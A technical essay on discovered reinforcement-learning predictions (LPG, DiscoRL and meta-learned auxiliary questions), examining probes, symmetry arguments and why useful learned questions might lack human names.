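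A single value doesn't contain enough information to separate the size of a reward from its delay. Suppose that in one state the agent is about to receive a reward of 0.61, and in another it will receive a reward of 1 a hundred steps later. At a discount of 0.995, both states have a value of about 0.61, so no probe can tell them apart from that value alone. At a discount of 0.9, the first state's value is still 0.61, but the second's is almost 0.

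So y contains more than an ordinary value function does, but this comparison is between 30 numbers and one. A probe might also have recovered several horizons from 30 predictions with random cumulants, which Oh and colleagues did not test. It is more impressive that one probe worked across different gridworlds. LPG seems to encode values in y in a fairly consistent way, rather than in a new way for each environment.

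Temporal-difference learning provably converges to the correct values when an agent stores them in a table. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions, y, could in principle cycle forever. Oh and colleagues tested whether y converges by starting it from two different random settings in each of 128 gridworlds. The two versions converged to almost the same numbers.

Oh and colleagues trained LPG-V, a version of LPG with an ordinary value function in place of y. If y were only a complicated way of storing values, LPG-V should have worked as well as LPG. It did much worse, and was not clearly better than A2C, the standard hand-designed method they used for comparison. This suggests that the extra information in y matters, although LPG-V had only one value function, and several with different discounts might have done as well as LPG.

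LPG also worked on Atari games, which were not used during discovery. New agents trained with it beat the human reference score in 14 games, though LPG performed worse than A2C overall.

### DiscoRL

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for the *Nature* article *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describes a much larger system called DiscoRL. Its agents have five outputs.

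| Output | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| π | State | Probability of each action |
| y | State | None assigned |
| z | State and action | None assigned |
| q | State and action | Action value: the discounted reward to expect after taking the action |
| p | State and action | The agent's policy on the next step |

The last two have fixed meanings. Oh and colleagues included them so that discovery could concentrate on finding something new for y and z.

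The agent represents q and the learned predictions differently. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, explains that q is a set of probabilities over 601 categories, each of which stands for a fixed number. Averaging those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and applying a fixed formula gives the action value. The learned predictions are also lists of probabilities, 600 long in the released version, but their categories have no preset meaning. What each category means depends on how the learning rule has come to use it.

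The learning rule is a network called the meta-network. Like LPG, it reads a stretch of experience backwards. It receives the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, and produces a complete target policy π̂ and targets ŷ and ẑ. The agent then reduces

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and L_aux trains q and p towards hand-written targets.

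The outer loop works much as it did for discovered auxiliary tasks, but it adjusts the meta-network to increase the agents' reward. It unrolls 20 updates, and the meta-network learns from many agents in different games at once. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the first full version, Disco57, used 128 agents playing the 57 Atari games and took 64 hours on 1,024 of Google's TPU cores.

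Twenty updates are a tiny part of an agent's training. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an agent's life during DiscoRL's discovery lasted 20 million to 200 million steps.

### Why the learned predictions need not be GVFs

For a GVF, the target is c′ + γ′ v(s′). The cumulant c′ comes from the agent's data, and with a constant discount γ′ below 1, exactly one set of values equals the expected target in every state. The meta-network could learn to produce targets of this form, but it could also multiply two later predictions together, or set a target that depends on whether the policy is about to become more decisive. A person might not be able to find a cumulant or a discount in such targets.

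There may not even be a single correct answer. Suppose an agent walks around a ring of states forever, and the target for its prediction in each state is 1 if its prediction in the next state is above one half, and 0 otherwise. If all its predictions start above one half, they move to 1 and stay there, and if they all start below, they move to 0. Nothing in the environment makes either outcome more correct. This can't happen with a GVF. For example, with a cumulant of 0 and a discount of 0.9, the predictions shrink to 0 wherever they start.

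In the ring, the effect of the agent's earlier answers on the target never fades, so the question is not separate from the answer, unlike in a GVF. LPG's convergence test showed no sign of this problem in gridworlds. The test would be worth repeating with DiscoRL, which has many more outputs and learns in far more complicated environments.

DiscoRL's targets also depend on what happened earlier in training, because the meta-network has a memory that carries over from one update to the next. Luo tested this memory in Disco103, a later version of the rule. Agents learned Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, with rewards a thousand times smaller than usual, while Luo repeatedly overwrote the memory with one copied from another agent's training. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, the agents scored 0.93 when the copied memory came from training with equally small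 rewards, but 0.02 when it came from training with rewards a thousand times larger than usual.

The meta-network's weights were the same in both cases, so the same rule can affect learning very differently depending on its memory. Luo's test doesn't separate the targets for y and z from the target for the policy. But it means that anyone describing what y predicts might have to specify the point in training and the preceding experience.

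The meta-network never sees the screen, which limits what y and z can be about. In Ms Pacman, a ghost can affect a target only through rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's own outputs. This limit is fairly loose, because those outputs depend on the screen even before training. Still, it would not be surprising if y and z were largely about future rewards and future policies, since these are most of what the meta-network receives.

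### How much do the predictions help?

Agents that learned with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than with any hand-designed rule in the comparison, including MuZero, a strong method that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, with each game's score on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player.

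Disco57 was discovered on the 57 Atari games, so other environments are a fairer test of its generality. In these tests, each new agent started from random weights and learned with the frozen rule. Disco57 beat the published methods it was compared with on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. It was competitive in the survival game Crafter and came third on the leaderboard of the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest in a very difficult dungeon game.

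Oh and colleagues discovered Disco103 on 103 environments, adding ProcGen and a set of first-person 3D tasks to the Atari games. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks.

The advantage may not hold for every kind of agent. Gaspard trained small agents with Disco103 for 4 million steps on six tasks, including four Atari games that the agents read from the console's memory instead of the screen. DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, had a higher average score on four of the six. Disco103 averaged more on Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest, though the gap on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between runs. The Disco103 agents had far less training than those in the *Nature* article. They also sampled actions from their policies, while the DQN agents always took the action with the highest estimated value, which may have favoured DQN.

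To measure how much y and z contribute, Oh and colleagues reran discovery with agents that had neither. The resulting rule did clearly worse on Atari. These agents still had the ordinary action value, so the learned predictions must add something to it. Removing the action value instead also hurt performance a lot, which suggests that y and z don't fully replace it.

This is better evidence than Veeriah and colleagues had for their discovered questions, because the meta-network could adapt to the missing predictions during discovery. However, Oh and colleagues compared learned predictions only with no predictions. They did not try filling y and z with random predictions, which did surprisingly well as auxiliary tasks, or with sensible ones written by hand.

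### Looking at what the predictions respond to

In the *Nature* article, Oh and colleagues then examined the predictions of agents that had learned with Disco57.

They first plotted how confident y was as an agent played. Confidence is high when most of y's probability is on a few categories and low when it is spread evenly. In Ms Pacman, sharp rises in confidence often came shortly before large rewards. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, these rises often came before moments when the agent strongly preferred one action.

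These plots suggest that y is related to upcoming events, and roughly when y matters. They don't show what y represents, because they show only how concentrated the probabilities are and not which categories they fall on. Two very different events could produce the same rise in confidence. It would also help to know how often confidence rose when nothing important followed.

Oh and colleagues computed how much a small change to each pixel on the screen would alter each of the agent's outputs. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the learned predictions were most sensitive to distant enemies, the policy to nearby enemies, and the value to the scoreboard.

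This fits the idea that y and z depend on events further ahead than the policy does, since an enemy far up the screen doesn't matter for the next action but will matter soon. But the result for the value function is a good reason for caution. A value function is known to predict future reward, yet this one is sensitive to the scoreboard, presumably because the score indicates how far the game has progressed. Someone who saw only the map of sensitive pixels could easily have concluded that the agent was predicting its score display. The same mistake is possible with y and distant enemies.

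### Probing for rewards and indecision

In the most systematic of these analyses, Oh and colleagues collected data from agents playing ten Atari games, then trained neural networks, called probes, to predict several named quantities from either the learned predictions, the policy or the value. The probes predicted two of these quantities better from the learned predictions than from the policy or the value: whether a large reward was coming, and the future entropy of the policy.

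A policy's entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one particular action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. So y and z contain information about whether the agent will soon be in a situation where it has a clear preference among actions.

A person can easily state both quantities. Whether a large reward is coming is nameable in the full sense, because a person could compute it from the game. Future policy entropy is a fact about the agent, so someone who knew everything about Breakout but had no access to the agent could not compute it. An engineer writing questions by hand would be unlikely to choose it, but it makes sense for a learning rule, because an upcoming decision may be a good place to change the policy carefully.

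The predictions' advantage over the policy may be partly due to their size. An Atari policy consists of at most 18 probabilities, and each learned prediction is much longer, which gives the probe more inputs. The meta-network also computes its targets from rewards and policies, so it would be strange if the predictions contained no information about either.

### What a successful probe establishes

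A successful probe shows that someone could work out a named quantity from a prediction, but not that the prediction is about that quantity.

The robot driving towards a wall gives a simple example. Suppose its motors draw one unit of charge per step, and it predicts how much charge the drive will use, with a discount of 0.9. The answers are 1 one step before impact, 1.9 two steps before and 2.71 three steps before. A researcher who doesn't know the question trains a probe to recover the answers to the collision question, which are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The probe can do this perfectly by subtracting the robot's answer from 10 and dividing by 9:

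(10 − 2.71) / 9 = 0.81

The researcher might conclude that the robot is predicting collisions when it is predicting charge. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because collisions and charge always vary together in it.

The relationship between charge use and the timing of collisions would change if the robot drove over thick carpet at the same speed and its motors drew twice the charge. After the robot had learned about the carpet, its charge predictions would double, while the correct answers about the timing of collisions would stay the same. The old probe would then give (10 − 5.42) / 9, or about 0.51, for a robot three steps from the wall. We can therefore find out what a prediction is about by changing the environment so that the candidate names imply different values, letting the agent relearn, and seeing which name still fits.

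In Ms Pacman, for example, researchers could change the size of some rewards without changing the maze or how the ghosts move. If y changed with the rewards, that would support the name "large reward coming". If y kept marking the same events, it might be about something else that usually accompanies large rewards, such as a ghost within reach. The probes in the *Nature* article use data from ordinary play, where large rewards and the things that accompany them tend to occur together.

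Even a name that passes this test may describe only part of the prediction. A probe for large rewards could succeed using only a small fraction of the information in y. To find out whether the named part is what makes y useful, researchers could run discovery with hand-written predictions of large rewards and policy entropy in place of y and z. If the new rule did as well as Disco57, those two quantities would explain most of what makes y and z useful.

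A probe's failure to find a quantity is also hard to interpret, because the prediction might not contain the quantity or the probe might be too simple to extract it.

### How the rule uses the predictions

Two further experiments in the *Nature* article examine how the meta-network uses y and z, which people can study without knowing what y and z mean.

In the first, Oh and colleagues slightly changed the predictions that the meta-network received for later time steps, and its target for an earlier step changed substantially. The rule therefore builds its targets partly from the agent's predictions for later steps, as temporal-difference learning does, although nobody designed the meta-network to do this. Something similar had emerged in LPG.

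Building targets from later predictions is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping supports the idea that y and z are about the future and don't just summarize the present screen. It doesn't make them GVFs, because the ring example bootstraps too.

In the second experiment, the agents learned Ms Pacman while the researchers replaced the y and z inputs to the meta-network with zeros. Performance dropped substantially when they did this only for calculating ŷ and ẑ, which prevents bootstrapping. It dropped further when they also did it for calculating the target policy.

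If y and z were only auxiliary tasks, the policy's target would not depend on them, and the second change should have made no difference. So DiscoRL's learning rule uses the predictions to determine how the policy changes, which neither Veeriah and colleagues' agent nor Kearney and colleagues' agent did. The predictions also shape the encoder, but the agent doesn't use them when it acts.

Some of the loss may come from disruption, because the meta-network always received real predictions during discovery and never learned to handle inputs of all zeros. But discovery without y and z also gave a worse rule, even though the meta-network could adapt to their absence, so disruption is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

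As with auxiliary tasks, the trained agent doesn't need y or z to play, so even a perfect translation of these predictions would not directly explain why it turned left in a particular maze. It would help to explain why the rule had earlier made turning left more likely.

### Work with the released rule

Oh and colleagues released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can examine it. It is also quite small, with 754,778 parameters in Asystemoffields's version for the programming library PyTorch, in *disco-103*. That is fewer than many of the agents it trains. However, Luo points out that the original team analyzed what the predictions mean in Disco57, not Disco103. The released rule's predictions may therefore differ in content from those in the published analysis.

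The follow-up papers from 2026 mostly don't examine what the predictions contain. Luo's audit is about the meta-network's memory. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* comes closer, because it measures the entropy of the prediction that became almost uniform when several agents learned together. It reports about 8.485 nats (a nat is a unit of information) and describes the prediction as having 600 categories. But the entropy of a distribution over 600 categories is at most ln 600, or about 6.40 nats, which it reaches when all the categories are equally likely. Either the figure is wrong or it is for something other than a single 600-way prediction.

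That figure doesn't affect the finding that the policy collapses without the loss that trains this prediction. The policy's entropy fell by 0.228 in that collapse, so training the predictions may help partly by keeping the policy from becoming too decisive too early. If so, some of the benefit of y and z would be unrelated to what they predict, and no probe would find it.

Gaspard did not analyse the predictions either, but his experiment makes further analysis look more practical. He repeated the discovery procedure from random weights, using small agents, a prediction of 600 numbers and 16 artificial environments that he generated with random neural networks. The run took about 616 hours of computing time on ordinary graphics cards. The resulting rule was usually worse than DQN, but it beat the untrained rule on all 26 games he tested, including six designed by people. At this scale, researchers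 could run discovery several times from different random starts and compare what the predictions contain. Gaspard made only one run, so it is not yet clear whether discovery repeatedly finds the same predictions or finds different ones that work about equally well.

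## Why might a useful question have no human name?

No one seems to have reported a discovered question that clearly helped an agent but that careful readers tried and failed to name. There are still four reasons to expect such questions: one answer can fit many questions, an agent can mix several questions together, a question may matter only for the features it trains, and the questions keep changing during training. But most discovered questions may have names that hardly anyone has looked for.

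These possibilities are easiest to tell apart in agents like the one built by Veeriah and colleagues, whose questions have explicit cumulants and discounts.

### One answer can fit many questions

A question determines its correct answer, but an answer doesn't determine its question. Choose any value v(s) for each state and any discount γ below 1. Those values are the correct answer to the question whose average cumulant on the step out of each state is

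c(s) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

This follows from the GVF equation, because adding γ E[v(s′)] to both sides gives back v(s).

In a made-up example, an agent alternates between two places, A and B, whatever it does, and its answer is 1 at A and 0 at B. The formula gives a cumulant of 1 − γ × 0 = 1 on leaving A and 0 − γ × 1 = −γ on leaving B, so three different discounts give three different questions with the same answer.

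| Discount | Cumulant on leaving A | Cumulant on leaving B | Answer at A | Answer at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The question in the top row is "is the agent at A?" The question in the bottom row looks like a running total of gains and losses over about the next ten steps. Someone who read only its cumulant and discount might not notice that, in this world, its answer also depends only on whether the agent is at A.

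The formula is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the policy and discount are fixed, each set of state values matches exactly one state-only reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their policies random. For any discount and any choice of values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

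We can tell the three questions apart if the world changes. Suppose someone locks the agent in A, so that it gets a cumulant of 1 on every step. Once it has relearned its answers, they are 1, 2 and 10. Cao and colleagues similarly show that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discounts, can reveal its reward up to a constant.

The choice of question can therefore matter in a new environment even if it made no difference in the old one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested this in a toy problem with two expert policies. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward function explained both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

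Questions with the same final answer can also differ in how the agent learns that answer. Suppose both estimates in the example start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. With a discount of 0, the estimate for B is already correct and stays at 0. With a discount of 0.9, the first update moves it to −0.09, and later updates have to return it to 0. The two questions therefore train the encoder differently, so a meta-gradient could favour one over the other for reasons unrelated to how easy they are to read.

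This difference shrinks when the learning target includes many steps of real cumulants. In Atari, Veeriah and colleagues' agent used up to 20 steps before using its own estimate. With all 20 steps and a discount of 0.9, that estimate has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Several questions with the same answer might therefore train the encoder in almost the same way, and the agent could end up with any of them.

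A reader who can't interpret a cumulant should therefore also plot the answer across many states. This is equivalent to rewriting the question with a discount of 0 and the answer as its cumulant. The answer may be simple, much as different questions had similar answers in Monsoon World. In that case the question does have a name, but a reader would not have found it by looking at the original cumulant. If the answer is just as obscure, there must be another reason the question is hard to name.

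### Questions can be mixed together

Suppose a robot has two questions with the same discount, one about its bump sensor and one about its motor current. An engineer replaces their cumulants with these two:

- 0.6 × bump + 0.8 × current
- −0.8 × bump + 0.6 × current

Both new questions are harder to name than the originals, but no information is lost, because weighted sums of the two new answers give back the old ones. This kind of mixing is a rotation. If the two cumulants are the coordinates of a point, the engineer has turned the axes.

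The encoder learns exactly the same thing from the mixed questions as from the readable ones if each answer is a weighted sum of the encoder's features, the loss is the squared error, plain gradient descent trains the answers, and all the questions share a discount.

The derivation below uses only the standard temporal-difference updates, but it does not come from any published paper. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) write the same updates in matrix form in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*.

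Let x be the list of features for the current state, x′ the features for the next state, and u the list of cumulants. W is a table of answer weights with one row per question, so the answers are Wx. The errors in the answers are

δ = u + γWx′ − Wx

Gradient descent adds αδxᵀ to the answer weights, where α is the step size and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. It also pushes the features in the direction Wᵀδ. The answers affect the encoder only through this push.

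Now mix the questions with a rotation R, which is a table of numbers for which RᵀR is the identity (multiplying by it changes nothing). The cumulants become Ru and the answer weights become RW. The new errors are

Ru + γRWx′ − RWx = Rδ

and the new push on the features is

(RW)ᵀRδ = WᵀRᵀRδ = Wᵀδ

This is the same push as before, so the encoder changes in the same way. The new answer weights are RW + αRδxᵀ = R(W + αδxᵀ), which is what the original weights would have become, still mixed by R. The argument therefore applies to every later update. It also works for targets that sum cumulants over several steps.

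Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 in the bump answer and 1 in the current answer, and the errors are 2 and 1. The push on that feature is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. After the engineer's mixing, the weights are 2.6 and −1.8 and the errors are 2 and −1, so the push is still 2.6 × 2 + (−1.8) × (−1) = 7.

Auxiliary questions affect the policy only through the encoder, so an agent with the readable pair of questions and an agent with the rotated pair would behave identically throughout training and have the same main-task loss. The meta-gradient would therefore not favor the readable pair. A set of 128 questions can be rotated through 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 independent angles, and almost all of the resulting sets would blend many signals into every question.

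Le Lan and colleagues study which features temporal-difference learning can settle on, and their result fits this argument. Their condition on these features depends on the cumulants only through a table that compares every pair of states. Each entry is the sum, over all questions, of the product of the two states' cumulants. Rotating the questions leaves this table, and therefore the condition, unchanged.

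#### What breaks the symmetry

Veeriah and colleagues' agent meets some of these conditions, since its answers are weighted sums of the features and its loss is the squared error. But three other parts of the design treat the mixed and unmixed questions differently.

The question network keeps each cumulant between about −1.57 and 1.57. If two cumulants are both 1.5, turning the axes by 45 degrees makes them 2.12 and 0, and the network can't produce 2.12. The limit matters less for small cumulants because it hardly changes them.

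In Atari, each question also has its own discount. Mixing questions with discounts of 0.5 and 0.9 gives a prediction that no single discount can describe, though questions with nearly equal discounts can still mix freely. In the gridworlds, the researchers set the discount by hand, so mixing should have been easier there.

The third difference is the optimizer. Veeriah and colleagues used RMSProp for the agent and Adam for the question network. Both optimizers divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Suppose the gradients for two weights are always 4 and 0, so the steps are proportional to 1 and 0. With the engineer's mixing, the gradients become 2.4 and −3.2, and the steps are proportional to 1 and −1. Mixing the original steps would instead give 0.6 and −0.8, so the two agents no longer match.

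RMSProp may have made little difference in Atari, though. The researchers used a large constant, 0.1, in RMSProp's divisor and multiplied the answers' loss by 0.0001. If that small multiplier made the gradients for the answer weights tiny, the constant would have made up most of the divisor, and RMSProp would have acted much like plain gradient descent on those weights.

So the symmetry is only approximate in practice, and some mixtures will work better than others. But none of these three design choices is related to whether a person can read the result. Other choices might do more to make it readable. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, lists two ways to make cumulants describe independent features: giving each cumulant separate parameters and pushing most cumulants towards zero. For example, a penalty on absolute size would be 1 for cumulants of 1 and 0, but 1.4 for the mixed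 version, 0.6 and −0.8.

Researchers could test for mixing by training several agents from different random starts. If mixing is the problem, individual questions should differ from run to run, but weighted sums of one run's questions should closely reproduce another's. The researchers could then search for a rotation that makes the questions readable.

### The question may matter only for the features it trains

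Two sets of questions can train the same features even when neither is a mixture of the other. Suppose a world has two states and the encoder has room for only one feature. If one question has the answers 3 and 1 in those states, and another has the answers 1 and 3, the feature that best fits both questions has the same value in each state. A single question whose answer is 5 in both states trains the same feature. The policy receives only the feature, so it is unaffected by which questions produced it.

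Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that each prediction is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, and that there is no other limit on the features the encoder can produce. The features with the lowest average squared error then capture the principal components of the set of answers, which are the patterns across states whose weighted sums best reproduce the whole set. If an agent has 1,000 questions and 16 features, changing one question will usually make little difference to the 16 patterns.

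Bellemare and colleagues tried different sets of questions in a gridworld with four rooms and 104 states. One set contained only the question of how much reward the agent would get if it moved at random. A person can easily understand this question, but the features trained on it captured little more than the general distance to the goal. They didn't support a good policy, even when the researchers allowed more of them.

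A second set had 1,000 questions that would be much harder to name. For each one, the researchers gave every state a random weight and looked for a policy that made the weighted sum of the states' values as large as possible. Such a policy tends to do well from states with positive weights and badly from states with negative ones. Because the weights are arbitrary, it is hard to describe any single question except by its formula. Yet the features trained on these questions picked out rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant places, and they supported much better policies.

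The difference in number between one question and 1,000 doesn't fully explain the result. A third set also had 1,000 questions, about randomly chosen policies, but its features were even worse than those from the single question because almost all of these policies avoid the goal. The questions have to vary in a useful way as a set, even if none of them means much on its own.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion about random cumulants. They analyse an idealised agent with infinitely many questions, whose answer weights stay at their random starting values while the features learn. For a given environment, policy and discount, the statistics of the final features depend only on the covariance of the cumulants, which measures how their values in different states vary together, and not on the content of any particular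 cumulant.

Discounts can lose their individual meaning in the same way. If the idealised agent predicts reward at several discounts, it learns the same features as it would if every prediction used the average discount. Someone who interpreted each discount would learn no more about the features than someone who knew only the average.

These are strong assumptions. Lyle and Rowland also trained the answer weights in a gridworld where the agent made 20 predictions of the same value function. At first, the feature they plotted came to resemble a smooth pattern across the rooms, roughly as the theory suggests, but it later became very uneven. Veeriah and colleagues also trained the answer weights, and they used 128 questions, so the theory is only a rough guide to their agent.

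Some of the benefit of random questions may not depend on their content. In Lyle and Rowland's analysis, if an agent predicts only reward and never receives any, its features can shrink to zero. Random cumulants prevent this by giving the agent something nonzero to predict, which may be why they help in Atari games with rare rewards. In Lyle and Rowland's tests, random cumulants did particularly well in one such game, Montezuma's Revenge, but learning was unstable in Seaquest, where rewards are common. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* describes the problem in games like Seaquest as interference.

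#### Why did random questions fail in 2019?

Random questions did badly in Veeriah and colleagues' harder test, but Zheng and colleagues' random questions later did well in the same kind of test. The earlier poor result is surprising if single questions matter so little.

Veeriah and colleagues may have used too few random signals. In their small empty room, Zheng and colleagues found that questions built from one random signal did worse than hand-written questions about bumping into walls. Performance rose as they added random signals, and with 64 it eventually matched that of the hand-written questions.

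But random questions can also work in small numbers. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) trained encoders on recorded Atari play using only random questions. Each cumulant was 1 in a randomly defined set of states and 0 elsewhere, and the policy was to act at random. An agent that estimated value as a weighted sum of the resulting features performed about as well as DQN on a number of games. The smallest networks did best with 10 or fewer questions and the largest with 50 to 100, all fewer than the 128 that Veeriah and colleagues used.

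Three other differences may have mattered.

The discount may help explain why random questions did poorly in Veeriah and colleagues' Atari experiments. Their question network produced each discount with a sigmoid function, which turns an output of 0 into a discount of 0.5. Untrained networks often produce outputs close to 0. If this one did, most of its random questions covered only about two steps, while Zheng and colleagues used a discount of 0.95, or about 20 steps. This can't explain the poor results in the gridworlds, where Veeriah and colleagues set the discount by hand.

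The size of the cumulants may also matter. If every cumulant is close to 0 or barely changes, the encoder has little to learn. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020), which also used random cumulants, reports a scaling factor of 100, tuned by hand so that the cumulants would range from −1 to 1. Veeriah and colleagues don't mention rescaling their random cumulants, whereas their discovered cumulants could grow during training if larger values helped.

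The third is what happens after the encoder. Zheng and colleagues put a hidden layer of 512 units between the encoder and the policy, so the policy could rearrange poor features. Veeriah and colleagues' policy was a weighted sum of the features, so it could do much less with poor ones. But Farebrother and colleagues also got good results from weighted sums, so this can't be the whole explanation.

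Researchers could test this by giving Veeriah and colleagues' agent random questions with longer discounts and larger cumulants. If these did as well as the discovered questions, the agent may mostly have discovered a good time horizon and scale, and people can easily name both. If they still did badly, the content of the discovered cumulants would probably matter.

A question's content may still matter. Le Lan and colleagues show that random cumulants are good choices only in environments with certain structures, and that cumulants chosen to suit the environment's dynamics can do better. Their method adapts the cumulants, and its features beat training from scratch in a four-room gridworld and in Mountain Car, a simple control problem. However, the theory describes the cumulants as a set, and a set can suit an environment even if none of its questions has a name.

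To test whether the benefit depends on particular questions, researchers could freeze the discovered questions, delete a random half and train a new agent on the rest. If performance is about the same whichever half remains, no single question is responsible for much of the benefit. Naming the questions one by one might then fail to explain why the set is useful.

### The questions keep changing

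A question may change before people have had time to name it. Veeriah and colleagues point out that their cumulants and discounts change during training because the outer loop keeps adjusting the question network and the policy keeps changing what the agent observes.

Third, a question depends on the encoder when the question network receives the encoder's output, as it did in the 57-game test. If a cumulant is the difference between two features, for example, it changes whenever those features do, even if the question network's own weights stay fixed. A name for such a question would have to specify the encoder it belongs to.

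The settings for the Atari experiments allow a rough estimate of how much the questions could change. Each update to the agent uses 32 stretches of play, each lasting 20 steps of four frames. If the agent uses each stretch once, 200 million frames allow about 78,000 updates to the agent and, with an unroll length of 10, about 7,800 updates to the questions. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about its step size per update, which was 0.0006. If the step size stayed constant, a weight that always moved in the same direction could shift by more than 4, enough to change a cumulant completely. It is unknown whether any cumulant changed this much.

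Mixing could also make single questions less stable. If many rotations of a set work about equally well, noise in the meta-gradient could slowly move the set from one to another while the answer weights adjust. A single question might then change from one signal to another during training, even though the set as a whole stayed much the same.

The changes may also be useful. Xu and colleagues' agent learned its entire learning target and became more efficient over time. They argue that learning the target during training lets the agent adapt as circumstances change. A discovered question could similarly change with what the encoder still has to learn, as the best target does in the one-weight example. It might concern the nearest room early in training and a distant one later. No single name would then fit the whole run, even if each version could be named.

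Researchers could check whether the questions change during training by saving the question network at regular intervals and running each copy on the same recorded games. To find out whether the changes help, they could train one group of new agents on the final questions alone and another on the full sequence in its original order. If the second group did much better, a description of the final questions would leave out part of what made the questions useful.

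### Perhaps few people have looked

All four explanations assume that people would have trouble naming the discovered questions, but there is very little evidence of this for questions from large environments. Neither Veeriah and colleagues nor Orra and colleagues described any of the questions their agents discovered there. Researchers could usually describe the questions from small environments, though those environments made the questions easier to describe.

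More patient readers might also do better, because people often name a pattern only after they have needed to talk about it. Chess players call it a "fork" when one piece attacks two others at once, but a beginner who noticed it would have to describe it at length. A reader who spent a few weeks with one game's cumulants might find several patterns worth naming.

Researchers could test whether lack of effort is the explanation by freezing a trained question network and showing people its cumulants and discounts alongside recorded play. The participants would propose a name for each question, write the named question as a formula, and check the formula against the network's cumulants on recordings they hadn't seen. The researchers would then train new agents on the named questions and compare them with agents trained on the frozen originals.

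If the names predicted the cumulants and the new agents did about as well, then the questions were readable as they stood and people simply hadn't tried. The other explanations predict different results:

- If one answer fits many questions, the readers should fail with the cumulants but succeed when they look at the answers.
- If the questions are mixed, the readers should succeed only after someone finds the right rotation.
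- If only the trained features matter, agents should do just as well with an unrelated set of questions that trains similar features, whether or not the readers find names.
- If the questions keep changing, names that fit one saved copy of the question network should stop fitting copies from other stages of training.

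## Can the search be limited to questions people can read?

Naming discovered questions after training could take weeks and still fail. Researchers could instead design the question network to produce only questions that have a readable form. Rafiee and colleagues' generate-and-test method is a simple example, since all its questions were about reaching a place. But this restriction can rule out useful questions, and a question in a readable form may still be hard to understand.

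### One question for each object

People often describe a scene by naming the objects in it. In *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, the agent splits each image into parts called slots, which ideally correspond to objects, and derives one cumulant from each slot.

The splitting method, slot attention, uses a network to turn the image into a grid of features. Each slot starts as a list of random numbers. Each location in the grid divides a fixed amount of attention among the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Each slot then updates its numbers, giving more weight to the locations where its share was larger. After three rounds, each slot should describe a different part of the image. A decoder redraws the image from the slots, and training reduces the difference between the copy and the original.

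Another small network turns each slot into a cumulant. The meta-gradient trains this network but not the slots, so redrawing the image determines which objects the questions can be about, and the main task determines what the agent predicts about them. The agent has five slots and five questions, and every question uses the main task's discount. The agent estimates action values from its answers and an ordinary representation of the image.

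The researchers compared this agent with Double DQN, a standard agent with no extra questions. They also compared it with agents that had five random questions, five hand-written ones, or five discovered by Veeriah and colleagues' method. They reported learning curves averaged over ten runs.

- In Collect Objects, a gridworld with four rooms, the agent earns 5 for a red object and 10 for a blue one if it collects the red one first. When the objects stayed in place, Double DQN did slightly better than the rest. When they moved after every episode, the agent with object-based questions learned much faster than the others.
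- In MiniGrid Dynamic Obstacles, where the agent must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, object-based questions had a small advantage.
- On the first level of CoinRun, a platform game, the agent with object-based questions did best. It also earned more on average when the level changed after every episode.

These comparisons may favour the object-based questions. Veeriah and colleagues usually used 128 questions, so a limit of five could hurt their method. The random questions may also have been unusually poor. The main text describes a question network with random weights, but according to an appendix, the cumulants were random numbers between −1 and 1. If the agent received new random numbers at every step, the correct answer was 0 in every state, and the encoder had nothing useful to learn from predicting it.

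When agents used the answers as inputs, they performed best with hand-written questions, and only the object-based questions came close. In Collect Objects, the hand-written cumulants were 1 when the agent reached the red object or a particular corridor. Discovering questions therefore had little advantage over writing them by hand in a small world where people already knew what mattered.

#### Do the slots match objects?

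The evidence is mostly pictures. In the examples shown, different slots capture the main objects, and one slot is empty. The researchers also mapped the answers in Collect Objects, with the red and blue objects fixed in place. The answer based on each object's slot was higher when the agent was near that object. They found it harder to draw such maps in other environments, where the agent's position is a poor summary of the whole image.

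Slot attention relies heavily on colour, so two objects of similar colour may share a slot. Small or constantly moving objects can also cause problems. Later methods may help with some of these problems. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes some that use motion and depth to follow objects between frames, and another that learns to reconstruct a pretrained vision network's features instead of pixels.

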